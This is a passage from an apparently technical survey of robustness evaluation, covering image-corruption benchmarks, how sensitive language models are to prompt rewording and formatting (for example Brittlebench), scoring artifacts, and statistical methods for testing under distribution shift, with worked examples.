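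"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" also tested whether predictions stay the same under small changes. When an image gradually changed in scale, ResNet-18 gave different labels to 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames. This measure needs no true labels, so a team can run it on live data.

An analyst who uses ImageNet-C's corruptions has to choose a maximum severity. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal image representations, leaves out severity 5, the highest level, because it often hides the object.

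In the tests for *SwordBench*, Gaussian noise at severity 3 already noticeably reduced the accuracy of CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, so the test remained demanding without the highest severity level.

### When training matches the test

Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the ImageNet-C corruptions and supplied four others, including speckle noise and mud-like spatter, for use during development. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) measured how a corruption shifts the activity inside a small network, then retrained the later layers on clean images while adding noise with the same pattern. With noise patterned on motion blur, accuracy on strongly blurred images was 64%, compared with 30% without noise. For most corruptions, noise patterned on a different corruption gave little or no benefit.

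Images from the web include blurred and compressed ones, so models trained on them have already seen some of the kinds of corruption that ImageNet-C tests. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that a high ImageNet-C score therefore no longer shows that a model can handle unfamiliar corruptions. Their replacement benchmark uses six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers.

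Part of their evidence that these distortions are new to the models is that the models are less accurate on them. This is weak evidence by itself, since a familiar distortion can also be hard. Their fine-tuning experiment is more informative. Training one large model on the exact distortions raised its average accuracy over the six from 57% to 88% and hardly changed its accuracy on clean images. The 88% figure alone would therefore badly overstate how well the model handles distortions it hasn't been trained on.

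Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory, and the best models matched or beat the best participants on most of the distortions. In 2019 people were still well ahead. For a factory with a blurry camera, though, ImageNet-C's blur is closer to the real risk than a mosaic is, whether or not the model was trained on blurred images.

### Where corruption robustness stands now

Recent tests of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, show that a model can lose little accuracy on average but a lot under particular corruptions. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 openly available models under 49 corruptions, most at three severities, for a total of 133 settings. One of the models, Molmo2-8B, answered 88.4% of questions correctly on clean images in MMBench, a general test of image understanding. Its average loss over the 133 settings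 works out at about 2 percentage points, but its worst loss was 33.9 points. Resizing and elastic distortion reduced accuracy the most across the models, so the average is of little use for a product that resizes images before the model receives them.

How severe a corruption looked to people was a poor predictor of how much it lowered scores. Mild glass blur lowered them by 8.1 points on average, while a strong reduction in brightness lowered them by 1.6. For some corruptions, a milder setting lowered scores more than a stronger one. These reversals could be sampling noise. Saxena and colleagues rule this out because they fixed the random seeds, but a fixed seed only makes a result repeatable, and another draw of the same corruption could give a different one. They also count reversals of any size, and with 869 questions a single answer is enough to produce one. The glass-blur result is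 much too large to be sampling noise.

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models on 849 questions under 19 corruptions at five severities. Accuracy fell from 52% to 45%, a net change in which 23% of the originally correct answers became wrong and 10% of the originally wrong ones became right. Sui and colleagues chose questions whose answers change under corruption, so these rates are higher than a random sample would give. They also found changes in confidence where the answer stayed the same, which is a calibration issue.

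A small loss of accuracy can also mean that the model was not using the image. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level reasoning, corruption slightly improved the average accuracy of one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. Without any image, the model lost only 7 points. Saxena and colleagues ran this no-image check for every model, and it takes little enough compute to include in any corruption test.

Testers also need to check that a corruption hasn't changed the correct answer. Mirroring the images left to right, with the questions unchanged, lowered the models' scores on MMBench by 6.9 points. If a question asks which object is on the left, mirroring changes the correct answer, so some of the answers marked wrong may have been right.

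## Rewording and reformatting prompts for language models

An analyst cannot add Gaussian noise to a sentence, because words have no numerical scale on which to make a small move. To test a language model, which takes a text (the prompt) and predicts what comes next, analysts instead make changes that should leave the right answer alone. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a study from Meta, sort these changes into four groups:

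- word-level changes: typing errors, split or merged words, extra spaces, and deleted common words such as "the" and "of"
- padding: a run of quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at both ends of the prompt
- added context: a persona for the model to adopt, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement
- paraphrase: the same question with other words, another sentence structure or a free rewrite

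The severity of a prompt change is a count or a probability instead of a standard deviation. Romanou and colleagues add five padding characters at each end and give each word a 50% chance of a typing error. This is a severe setting, since few users make that many errors and AESIA's police-report example changed only 5% of the words.

### Checking that the right answer stays the same

Romanou and colleagues accept a change to a prompt if the expected answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to reach it. They had GPT-5 judge 2,400 questions from six benchmarks, changed in the four ways most likely to alter the meaning: typing errors, deleted common words, merged words and split words. It found five failures, so 99.8% passed. Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases. The failures involved words essential to the logic of a question.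 For example, splitting "greater than" can destroy a comparison, and deleting "of" can make a quantity ambiguous.

Three people rated the quality of paraphrases written by GPT-4o from 1 to 5, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5. So on average, altered meaning can explain only a fraction of a percentage point of lost accuracy. They did not rate paraphrases from the code-writing benchmark, where this check was needed most.

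### What Brittlebench found

Romanou and colleagues used eight benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU (academic and professional subjects), ARC (school science), GPQA (graduate-level science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA and LogiQA. The other two are HumanEval, in which the model writes Python code, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The table gives the loss, in percentage points, from the most harmful change in each group. Each figure is an average over the six multiple-choice benchmarks, using prompts with no worked examples.

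| Model | Accuracy on original prompts | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
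| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | none |

The study's headline figure, a loss of up to about 21%, comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 21.6 points, or half of its correct answers, when quotation marks surrounded the prompt. Word-level changes lowered every model's accuracy by between 6 and 10 points, and model size made little difference. Paraphrases lowered most models' accuracy by about a point or less, and both Llama 3.1 models improved slightly. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model's paraphrase may make a question easier by standardising its wording, in which case paraphrases by people could lower accuracy more.

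GPT-5's row should be read with caution, partly because Romanou and colleagues ran the model with minimal reasoning and it may do better in normal use. Its losses are also oddly uniform. It lost between 3.5 and 5.7 points under each of the ten changes other than padding, typing errors and deleted words. One of the ten only put spaces around punctuation, and no other model lost more than 1.1 points under it. This uniformity suggests that the losses came from something those runs had in common, which could have been tested by repeating the original prompts under the same conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so neither commercial row describes the current state of the art.

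In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of written reasoning about images, 23% of GPT-5.2's responses were judged faulty with the original prompt asking for the reasoning, and 26% with a reworded version. With 50 scenarios per prompt, a gap this small could easily be chance.

On HumanEval, word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied broken words from the prompt into their code, which then failed to run. These drops are weak evidence about the models' ability to program, and splitting a variable name in two probably changes the task. The GSM8K results are harder to dismiss. Padding lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 65% to 20%, while added context raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 54% to 66%.

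Changes can also interact, as x1 and x3 do in g. When Romanou and colleagues applied two changes in turn to MMLU questions, Qwen3 8B lost up to about 45 points, far more than under any single change. The order of the changes also affected the result.

### Rankings

A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) in 63% of cases. The figure does not include GPT-5 or Claude. It also counts every reordering equally, including swaps between models with nearly equal scores, which can happen by chance on a small benchmark.

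The rank correlation between two rankings is 1 when they match exactly. With six models, swapping one neighbouring pair lowers it to 0.94. Changing the spaces around punctuation gave an average correlation of 0.91, equivalent to between one and two such swaps. Changing quotation marks gave 0.67 and changing line breaks gave 0.63, which both require much more reordering. A leaderboard based on one prompt format is therefore weak evidence of how models rank when their scores are only a few points apart.

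### Splitting the variance between questions and prompts

A model can get a question wrong because the question is hard or because of how the prompt is written. Romanou and colleagues separate the two with the law of total variance. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let pᵢ be the share of prompt versions under which the model gets question i right. If μ is the average of the pᵢ, then

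- the total variance of Y is μ(1 − μ)
- the item part is the average of (pᵢ − μ)², which measures how much questions differ in difficulty
- the prompt part is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which measures how often the same question switches between right and wrong

The two parts add up to the total. The item part equals the average of pᵢ² minus μ², and the prompt part equals μ minus the average of pᵢ². The averages of pᵢ² cancel, which leaves μ − μ². (In Sobol's more general decomposition, the item share is a first-order index and the prompt share a total-order index.)

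Suppose a model answers four questions under four prompts each, with success rates of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.

| Question | pᵢ | (pᵢ − μ)² | pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1406 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1406 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.0156 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.3906 | 0 |
| Average | μ = 0.625 | 0.1719 | 0.0625 |

The total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.2344. The prompt part is 0.0625, all of it from question 3. The brittleness score is the prompt part divided by the total, 0.0625/0.2344, or 27%.

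Prompts accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. On the MMLU and GPQA benchmarks, they accounted for more than half.

These shares are upper bounds, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once. If a model guesses at random on question 3, it will be right under about half of the prompts even if the wording has no effect, and the calculation will attribute that variation to the prompts. Repeated runs would add a third part to the split, for variation between runs of the same prompt.

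Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, separated random variation from prompt sensitivity without repeated runs. They gave eight open models a political questionnaire under 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other settings. For each combination, they calculated the random variation directly from the probabilities that the model assigned to the four possible answers. They counted the remaining variation between combinations as prompt sensitivity. The method needs access to those probabilities, which some commercial providers don't offer.

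A model can have a high brittleness score even when few of its answers change. If a model gets 98 out of 100 questions right under every prompt and the other two right half of the time, its total variance is 0.0099 and the prompt part is 0.005. Its score is therefore 51%, although the prompt affects its results on only two questions. Strong models can get high brittleness scores on easy benchmarks for this reason, and Romanou and colleagues attribute the high scores on MMLU and GPQA to saturation. The score also depends on which prompt changes are tested, since harsher ones raise it, and it does not count switches from one wrong answer to another.

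PromptSensiScore, a metric from 2024, avoids the division by total variance. For each question, it is the share of prompt pairs in which one prompt gives a right answer and the other a wrong one. In the example, question 3 differs in 4 of its 6 pairs, so the average over the four questions is 0.17. When answers are simply right or wrong and each question has n prompts, PromptSensiScore equals the prompt part multiplied by 2n/(n − 1). Reporting the prompt part with the brittleness score therefore gives readers both measures.

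### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Part of the measured sensitivity can come from the program that marks the answers. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the prompts asked for the answer on its own line, but the scorer searched the whole response and took the last option mentioned. A model that answered B and then explained why C was wrong was marked as answering C. On one test, this penalised the model with longer responses and created a false gap of 29.8 points.

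Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such problems explain much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the answer format but not the questions. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method they examined compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options, without letting it write a response. As an alternative, they let the model respond freely and had another language model, which knew the correct answer, judge the response.

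On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the conventional method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The average rank correlation between templates, for the same four open models, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

Their own data show sensitivity that scoring cannot explain. People checked the responses to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and on 27% of the questions the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. The share was 48% on GPQA and 14% even on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma 2's accuracy barely moved because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. With the judge, the rank correlation on GPQA for the four open models was still only 0.50.

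Hua and colleagues did not test typing errors or padding, so their results do not contradict the largest losses in Brittlebench. Both studies did test rewording, and both mostly found small changes in accuracy.

Brittlebench also departs from the conventional method. The model writes a response, and a program reads the letter inside a marked answer field. A missing field counts as a wrong answer, which probably inflates some of the losses. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7% when the prompt included worked examples and quotation marks. Random guessing gives 25% on questions with four options, so many of the responses probably had no readable answer.

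Romanou and colleagues separately tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 was less brittle when it wrote out its reasoning. They excluded questions where the program could not find an answer, so the results give a rough estimate of the accuracy loss that remains without missing answers. Typing errors, deleted common words and extra spaces lowered accuracy by 2.8 points without written reasoning and by 2.4 points with it. In the main results, these three changes lowered Claude's accuracy by 4.3, 4.6 and 6.5 points. Missing answers may account for some of the difference, but the separate analysis also gives more weight to large benchmarks. The remaining loss is small, but it is evidence that such changes affect a strong model's answers, not only their format.

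Replacing the program with a judge has its own risk, because the wording of the judge's prompt can also affect the results. *Critical or Compliant?* therefore tests the model's prompt and the judge's prompt separately, to show whether a change in results comes from the model or from the measurement. A judge is not always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues found that a program that recognises equivalent formulas gave results about as stable as the judge's.

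The simplest safeguard is to report missing answers separately from wrong ones. Whether a missing answer counts as a failure depends on how the response is used. A missing field hardly matters if a person reads the response, but if other software reads it, the system has failed even when the right answer is somewhere in the text.

### Two explanations from inside the model

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, start from the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model. At each layer, the model turns the prompt into a list of numbers h, called the hidden state. Two versions of a prompt give hidden states that differ by Δh. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a straight line, says that the log probability of the correct answer changes by about the gradient times Δh. The size of that change can therefore be at most

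‖gradient‖ × ‖Δh‖,

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product of the two still rose. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, whose middle layers move pictures of the same class closer together. They argue that language models are sensitive because they do not group equivalent prompts in this way. Typing errors usually moved the hidden state furthest and paraphrases least, which fits the pattern in Brittlebench. Liu and Chu attribute the larger effect of typing errors to misspellings splitting words into different tokens, the units of text that the model processes.

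The bound is weaker evidence than it looks. If the gradient has length 0.1 and Δh has length 70, the bound allows the log probability to change by 7, which is a factor of about 1,100 in probability. But if the gradient and Δh are at right angles, the predicted change is zero. A linear approximation is also unreliable over such long distances. In addition, only some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", and without it a model may be less likely to begin with a letter even when it knows the answer. Hua and colleagues found the same problem in conventional scoring.

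Liu and Chu also replaced one prompt's hidden state with the other's partway through the model and let the calculation continue. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average difference in log probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through, and to 0.73 at three quarters. They take this as proof that the distance causes the sensitivity. Some reduction was inevitable, though, because a prompt can affect the output only through the hidden states. The largest model they studied had 4 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold in much larger ones.

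Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, divide the model's score for the correct answer among combinations of words. They mask words in every possible combination and record the score each time. Their example is "green hand", an idiom for a beginner. If the score is 0 with both words masked, 0.2 with only "green" visible, 0.1 with only "hand" visible and 1.5 with both visible, the interaction is 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.2. This is the part of the score that comes from the two words appearing together.

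Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity (IPS) measures how much interactions change when the prompt template changes slightly, for example when "ANSWERS" is put in capitals. For each interaction that is large under either template, the change is divided by the average of the two sizes. The result is 0 if the interaction stays the same and 2 if it vanishes or changes sign. IPS is the average of these results over interactions, questions and pairs of templates.

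Across 50 open models, IPS ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even 1.27 is high, equivalent to every large interaction shrinking to less than a quarter of its size. Most large interactions were unstable even when the model gave the same answer both times, because changes in opposite directions cancelled. It is less clear how much this instability matters. The interactions add up to the model's score by construction, with one interaction for every masked version of the text, so the match does not prove that the model combines words in this way. The stronger evidence is that models with a higher IPS also changed their answers more often.

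Qin and colleagues found lower sensitivity in larger models, in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and in models that use all their parameters for every input rather than only some. Worked examples in the prompt also lowered it. In each case, the improvement came mainly from more stable interactions among a few words. Interactions among many words were the least stable to begin with and hardly improved.

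Worked examples do not help with every kind of prompt change. In Brittlebench, adding them increased the worst loss from padding for four of the six open-weight models, including Qwen3 8B, where it rose from 16.5 to 27.3 points. Qin and colleagues mostly varied capital letters and separators, so examples may make a model less sensitive to those changes but not to padding such as a row of quotation marks.

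The wording of the original request may also matter. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) rewrote 12,000 instructions ten times each and had a language model score the responses from 1 to 100. Scores varied less for instructions with higher average scores, which they call a scaling law. This is partly arithmetic, since one bad response both lowers the average and widens the spread, and scores near 100 have little room to vary. Their intervention is better evidence that wording matters, since rewriting requests with technical terms and explicit instructions, such as "validate function parameters" in place of "check the inputs", reduced the variation on coding tasks by 40.7%.

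## Testing under distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. It can occur when a hospital buys a new scanner or a lender starts advertising to students. Unlike blur or a typing error, it is a property of a whole collection of cases, so a model can fail because the mix of inputs has changed, even when every input is clean.

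### Three kinds of shift

Let P(x, y) be the probability that a case has input x and correct label y. It can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x)·P(y | x) = P(y)·P(x | y),

where P(y | x) is the distribution of labels among cases with the same input, and P(x | y) is the distribution of inputs among cases with the same label. The three standard types of shift differ in which part changes.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
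|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y \| x) | A lender attracts more students, but applicants with the same record repay as often as before. |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x \| y) | More patients have flu in winter, but flu causes the same symptoms. |
| Concept shift | P(y \| x) | possibly P(x) | A website tightens its rules, so comments it used to allow now count as toxic. |

The type of shift can depend on which features the model receives. If students repay less often than other applicants with the same record, and the lender doesn't record who is a student, the change in P(x) comes with a change in P(y | x). With a "student" field, the same event could be a pure covariate shift.

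### What can be tested without new labels

A change in the inputs is the easiest kind of shift to detect. The analyst trains a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and if it beats chance on cases it hasn't seen, the inputs differ. That difference doesn't show that accuracy has fallen. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) reports that an outlier detector flagged most images in one set of radar images, where the image classifiers remained accurate, and fewer in another, where they were less accurate.

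Under label shift, an analyst can estimate each label's new share from the model's outputs. Suppose a model flags 80% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones, and at a new clinic it flags 20% of all patients. If π is the share who are ill, then 0.80π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.20, which gives π = 20%. If 5% of patients at the old clinic were ill, accuracy falls from 94% to 92%, while the share of flagged patients who are ill rises from 46% to 80%. But the calculation assumes that the model still flags 80% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones. If a new scanner caused the extra flags, the calculation would still give 20%, and the analyst could not detect the mistake from the flag rate alone.

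No general test can detect concept shift without labels, because the labels can change while the inputs look the same. A small random sample of newly labelled cases is often enough for a first check. With 200 cases and an accuracy near 90%, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points.

### Four procedures

| Procedure | What it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Collect a shifted test set | labelled cases from another place, period or device | the new cases resemble those the model will meet |
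| Report accuracy by subgroup | the group of each test case | the list includes the groups that matter, and each has enough cases |
| Reweight existing test data to a target mix | the share of each group in the target population | accuracy within each group stays the same, and every group in the target occurs in the test data |
| Search for the worst reweighting | a maximum distance or a minimum subgroup size | the real shift is a change of mix that falls within the limit |

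Collecting new data gives the strongest evidence because it measures accuracy directly, whichever type of shift has occurred. It is also the only one of the four methods that can detect a new concept shift. But each new test set represents only one shift, so results from a second hospital may not hold at a third.

### Reweighting, step by step

Suppose a test set has 900 cases from group A, on which the model is 95% accurate, and 100 from group B, on which it is 70% accurate. The model gets 855 + 70 = 925 cases right, an overall accuracy of 92.5%. If the two groups are equally common where the model will be used, the expected accuracy is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%.

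The same estimate comes from giving each case a weight w, equal to its group's share in the target divided by its share in the test set. The weight is 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 for group A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for group B. Half of the estimate now depends on 100 cases, which makes it less precise. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5²) = 360.

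| Share of group B in the target | Expected accuracy | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.5% | 1,000 |
| 30% | 87.5% | 692 |
| 50% | 82.5% | 360 |
| 80% | 75.0% | 155 |

The formula uses only the weights, so it is a rough guide to the error. Here it slightly understates the error, because the model's mistakes are concentrated in the group with the large weight. The standard error of the 82.5% estimate is 2.3 points, which is what 268 ordinary cases would give.

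When inputs are continuous, the weight is the ratio of the new density to the old one, and even a modest shift can sharply reduce the effective sample size. Moving the mean of one normally distributed feature by one standard deviation reduces the effective size of a 1,000-case sample to 368. Moving the means of ten independent, normally distributed features by half a standard deviation each reduces it to 82.

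Reweighting cannot measure a model's accuracy on cases that are missing from the test data. Suppose a tenth of the target population are children, the test set contains none, and the rest of the population is split equally between groups A and B. The overall accuracy could be anywhere from 74% to 84%, depending on the model's accuracy on children, and no choice of weights narrows that range. An analyst should list the groups with no test cases and either report such a range or collect test cases from those groups.

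### The worst subgroup

When the future mix of groups is unknown, the analyst can report accuracy on the group where the model does worst. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a group as a combination of a label and an attribute that is irrelevant to the label but correlated with it in the training data. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* gives the example of a model that has seen few cows on beaches and mistakes one for an orca because of the background. Two animals and two backgrounds make four groups, and cows on beaches may be so rare that errors on them barely change the overall accuracy.

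Small groups make the minimum unreliable. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of clinical models, attributes its imprecise subgroup estimates to the small numbers of patients and medical events in each group. The minimum is also biased downwards. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of 20 groups of 100 cases, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 84%. Reporting each group's size and an interval for its estimate makes these problems easier to see.

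A list of groups can also miss the one that matters, such as older women at a particular clinic. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) therefore considers every subpopulation defined by chosen attributes and above a minimum size. In the example with groups A and B, if the attribute is the group itself, the worst subpopulation that makes up 10% of the population is group B, with 70% accuracy. The worst that makes up 20% is half B and half A, with 82.5% accuracy.

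The calculation can also start from a minimum acceptable accuracy and find how large a failing subpopulation can be. If the minimum is 80%, a subpopulation fails only if more than 60% of it comes from group B. Since B is 10% of the population, such a subpopulation can make up at most 0.10/0.60, or a sixth, of the whole. This threshold, called α*, is easy to explain to a customer as a guarantee that the model is at least 80% accurate on every subpopulation larger than a sixth of the whole. The guarantee covers only subpopulations defined by the chosen attributes. If the search could pick individual cases, the worst 7.5% for any model with 75 mistakes would be those 75 mistakes, with 0% accuracy.

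### How small a shift would overturn a result

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, measure the distance to the nearest distribution that overturns a finding, instead of limiting subgroup size. They take a number calculated from the data, such as a mean or a regression slope, and find the distribution P closest to the original P₀ under which that number equals zero. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(P/P₀) under P, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The s-value is exp(−divergence) for the closest P. A value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough to overturn the finding, and 0 means that no reweighting can.

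To apply this to a model's accuracy, subtract the pass mark, so that zero means the model only just passes. With groups A and B and a pass mark of 80%:

1. The margins are 95% − 80% = 0.15 for group A and 70% − 80% = −0.10 for group B.
2. The average margin is zero when group B makes up 60% of cases, since 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6 × 0.10.
3. Moving B from 10% to 60% gives a divergence of 0.6·ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4·ln(0.4/0.9) = 0.75.
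4. The s-value is exp(−0.75) = 0.47.

With more groups, many mixes have an average margin of zero, and the analyst needs the closest one. A theorem reduces this search to one unknown number, λ. If Z is the margin of a randomly drawn case's group, the s-value is the minimum of the average of exp(λZ) over all λ. In the two-group example, the minimum is at λ = −10.4, where the average is 0.9·exp(−1.56) + 0.1·exp(1.04) = 0.47, as before. The analyst gets the closest failing mix by multiplying each case's weight by exp(λZ), using the λ that gives the minimum, and rescaling the weights to add up to 1.

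This is a directional s-value, because only the mix of groups may change while the accuracy within each group stays fixed. The general version allows any reweighting, including extra weight on individual mistakes. Such a reweighting can raise the error rate from 7.5% to 20% with a divergence of only 0.08, so the s-value is 0.92. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, so the model passes the directional version and fails the general one. The general version is of little use for accuracy, because it depends only on the overall accuracy and the pass mark, so every model with 92.5% accuracy would score 0.92 with the same pass mark.

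Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets with almost identical regression lines, illustrates the s-value. All four have a slope of 0.5 and a p-value of 0.002. In the second set, the points follow a curve that rises and then falls, so the slope depends on which values of x are common, and the s-value is 0.63. In the fourth, every point but one has the same x, and that one point determines the slope. The s-value is 0, which indicates perfect stability, because no reweighting of the existing points can reverse the slope. One new observation could reverse it, though, so an s-value of 0 does not prove that a finding will hold on new data.

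*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach by also allowing inputs to move. Its measure is the smallest total penalty for raising the model's average loss to a chosen level. The penalty for moving an input is θ₁ times the squared distance moved, multiplied by the case's weight, and the penalty for increasing a case's weight is scaled by θ₂. An infinite θ₁ allows only changes in the mix of cases, and an infinite θ₂ allows only corruption of the inputs. Changing a label always has an infinite penalty, so the measure does not cover a website that changes its rules so that the same comment gets a different label.

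They compared ordinary training with two methods designed for robustness on the task of predicting whether Californians earn more than $50,000. Both methods improved stability, but the one designed for corrupted inputs did better when changing inputs carried a small penalty, and the one designed for high-loss cases did better when reweighting carried a small penalty. The ranking therefore depends on the ratio of θ₁ to θ₂, which the analyst has to choose. They also repeated the search while allowing only one feature to change. An indicator for being American Indian was among the most sensitive features, which led them to check accuracy by race. A small neural network was 82% accurate overall and 72% accurate for the worst group.

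### Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on shifted data?

If the most accurate model on familiar data were also the most accurate on shifted data, collecting shifted test sets would matter less. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original collection procedure. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking mostly stayed the same. In 2021, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues released WILDS, a collection of real shifts such as tissue slides from new hospitals. That same year, John Miller and colleagues reported that across many models and test sets, accuracy on shifted data rose almost linearly with accuracy on familiar data, a pattern they named "accuracy on the line".

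The line is straight only after a probit transform, which converts each accuracy into the point below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies. For example, 90% becomes 1.28 and 95% becomes 1.64. If a shift lowers every model's value by 0.5, a model with 90% accuracy falls to 78% and one with 95% falls to 87%, so the gap between them grows from 5 points on familiar data to 9 on shifted data.

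*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses the pattern to estimate accuracy without new labels. The analyst measures how often pairs of models agree on familiar data and on shifted data, then fits a line to those agreement rates. If the rates lie on a line, its slope and intercept should also convert accuracy on familiar data into accuracy on shifted data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested a related agreement-based method and found rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 on two shifted image sets. A method with a high rank correlation can order models or data sets, but its accuracy estimates can still be too high. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that methods that rely only on the tested model's outputs become less reliable under shift, because the shift biases those outputs too.

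Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present the strongest recent challenge to the pattern in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each shifted test set and recorded which cases each model got right. Their algorithm, OODSelect, then searched for the subset of cases on which accuracy correlated most negatively with accuracy on familiar data. The table shows the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

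| Shifted test set | Task | Cases | Largest inverse subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | any finding or none | 71,433 | 77% |
| CivilComments, other demographic groups | toxic or not | 52,823 | 47% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | tumour or normal tissue | 146,722 | 41% |
| VLCS, photographs from another collection | five kinds of object | 2,656 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | tumour or normal tissue | 129,838 | 27% |
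| Terra Incognita, another camera location | ten animal classes | 6,122 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | seven kinds of object | 3,929 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 in the subset. A search for negative correlations will find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured the final correlations on models that the search had not used. The correlation was still negative, though weaker, even when those models had a different architecture. It stayed positive in random subsets and was near zero in the cases that models most often got wrong.

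These checks make chance an unlikely explanation, but they hold out models, not patients, so they don't establish how common such cases will be at a new hospital. Wrong labels could also contribute, because a better model disagrees with a wrong label more often. The subset sizes need careful interpretation too, since a smaller core of strongly inverse cases can outweigh many neutral ones. One of the researchers warns in MIT EECS's account that the best model could be the worst for 6 to 75% of new data, but a correlation of −0.3 is too weak to support that. In the more cautious published abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues claim only that aggregation *can* create the positive pattern, where an earlier version had "often".

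An object-detection experiment shows how accuracy can fall on shifted data as it rises on data like the training set. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) strengthened the link between colour and vehicle type in the data from 0.75 to 0.9. Accuracy for trucks rose by 4.2% on data with the same colour bias, while the detection score for trucks fell by 21% on unbiased data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which carry no information about the label, can also break the usual pattern in which the two accuracies rise together.

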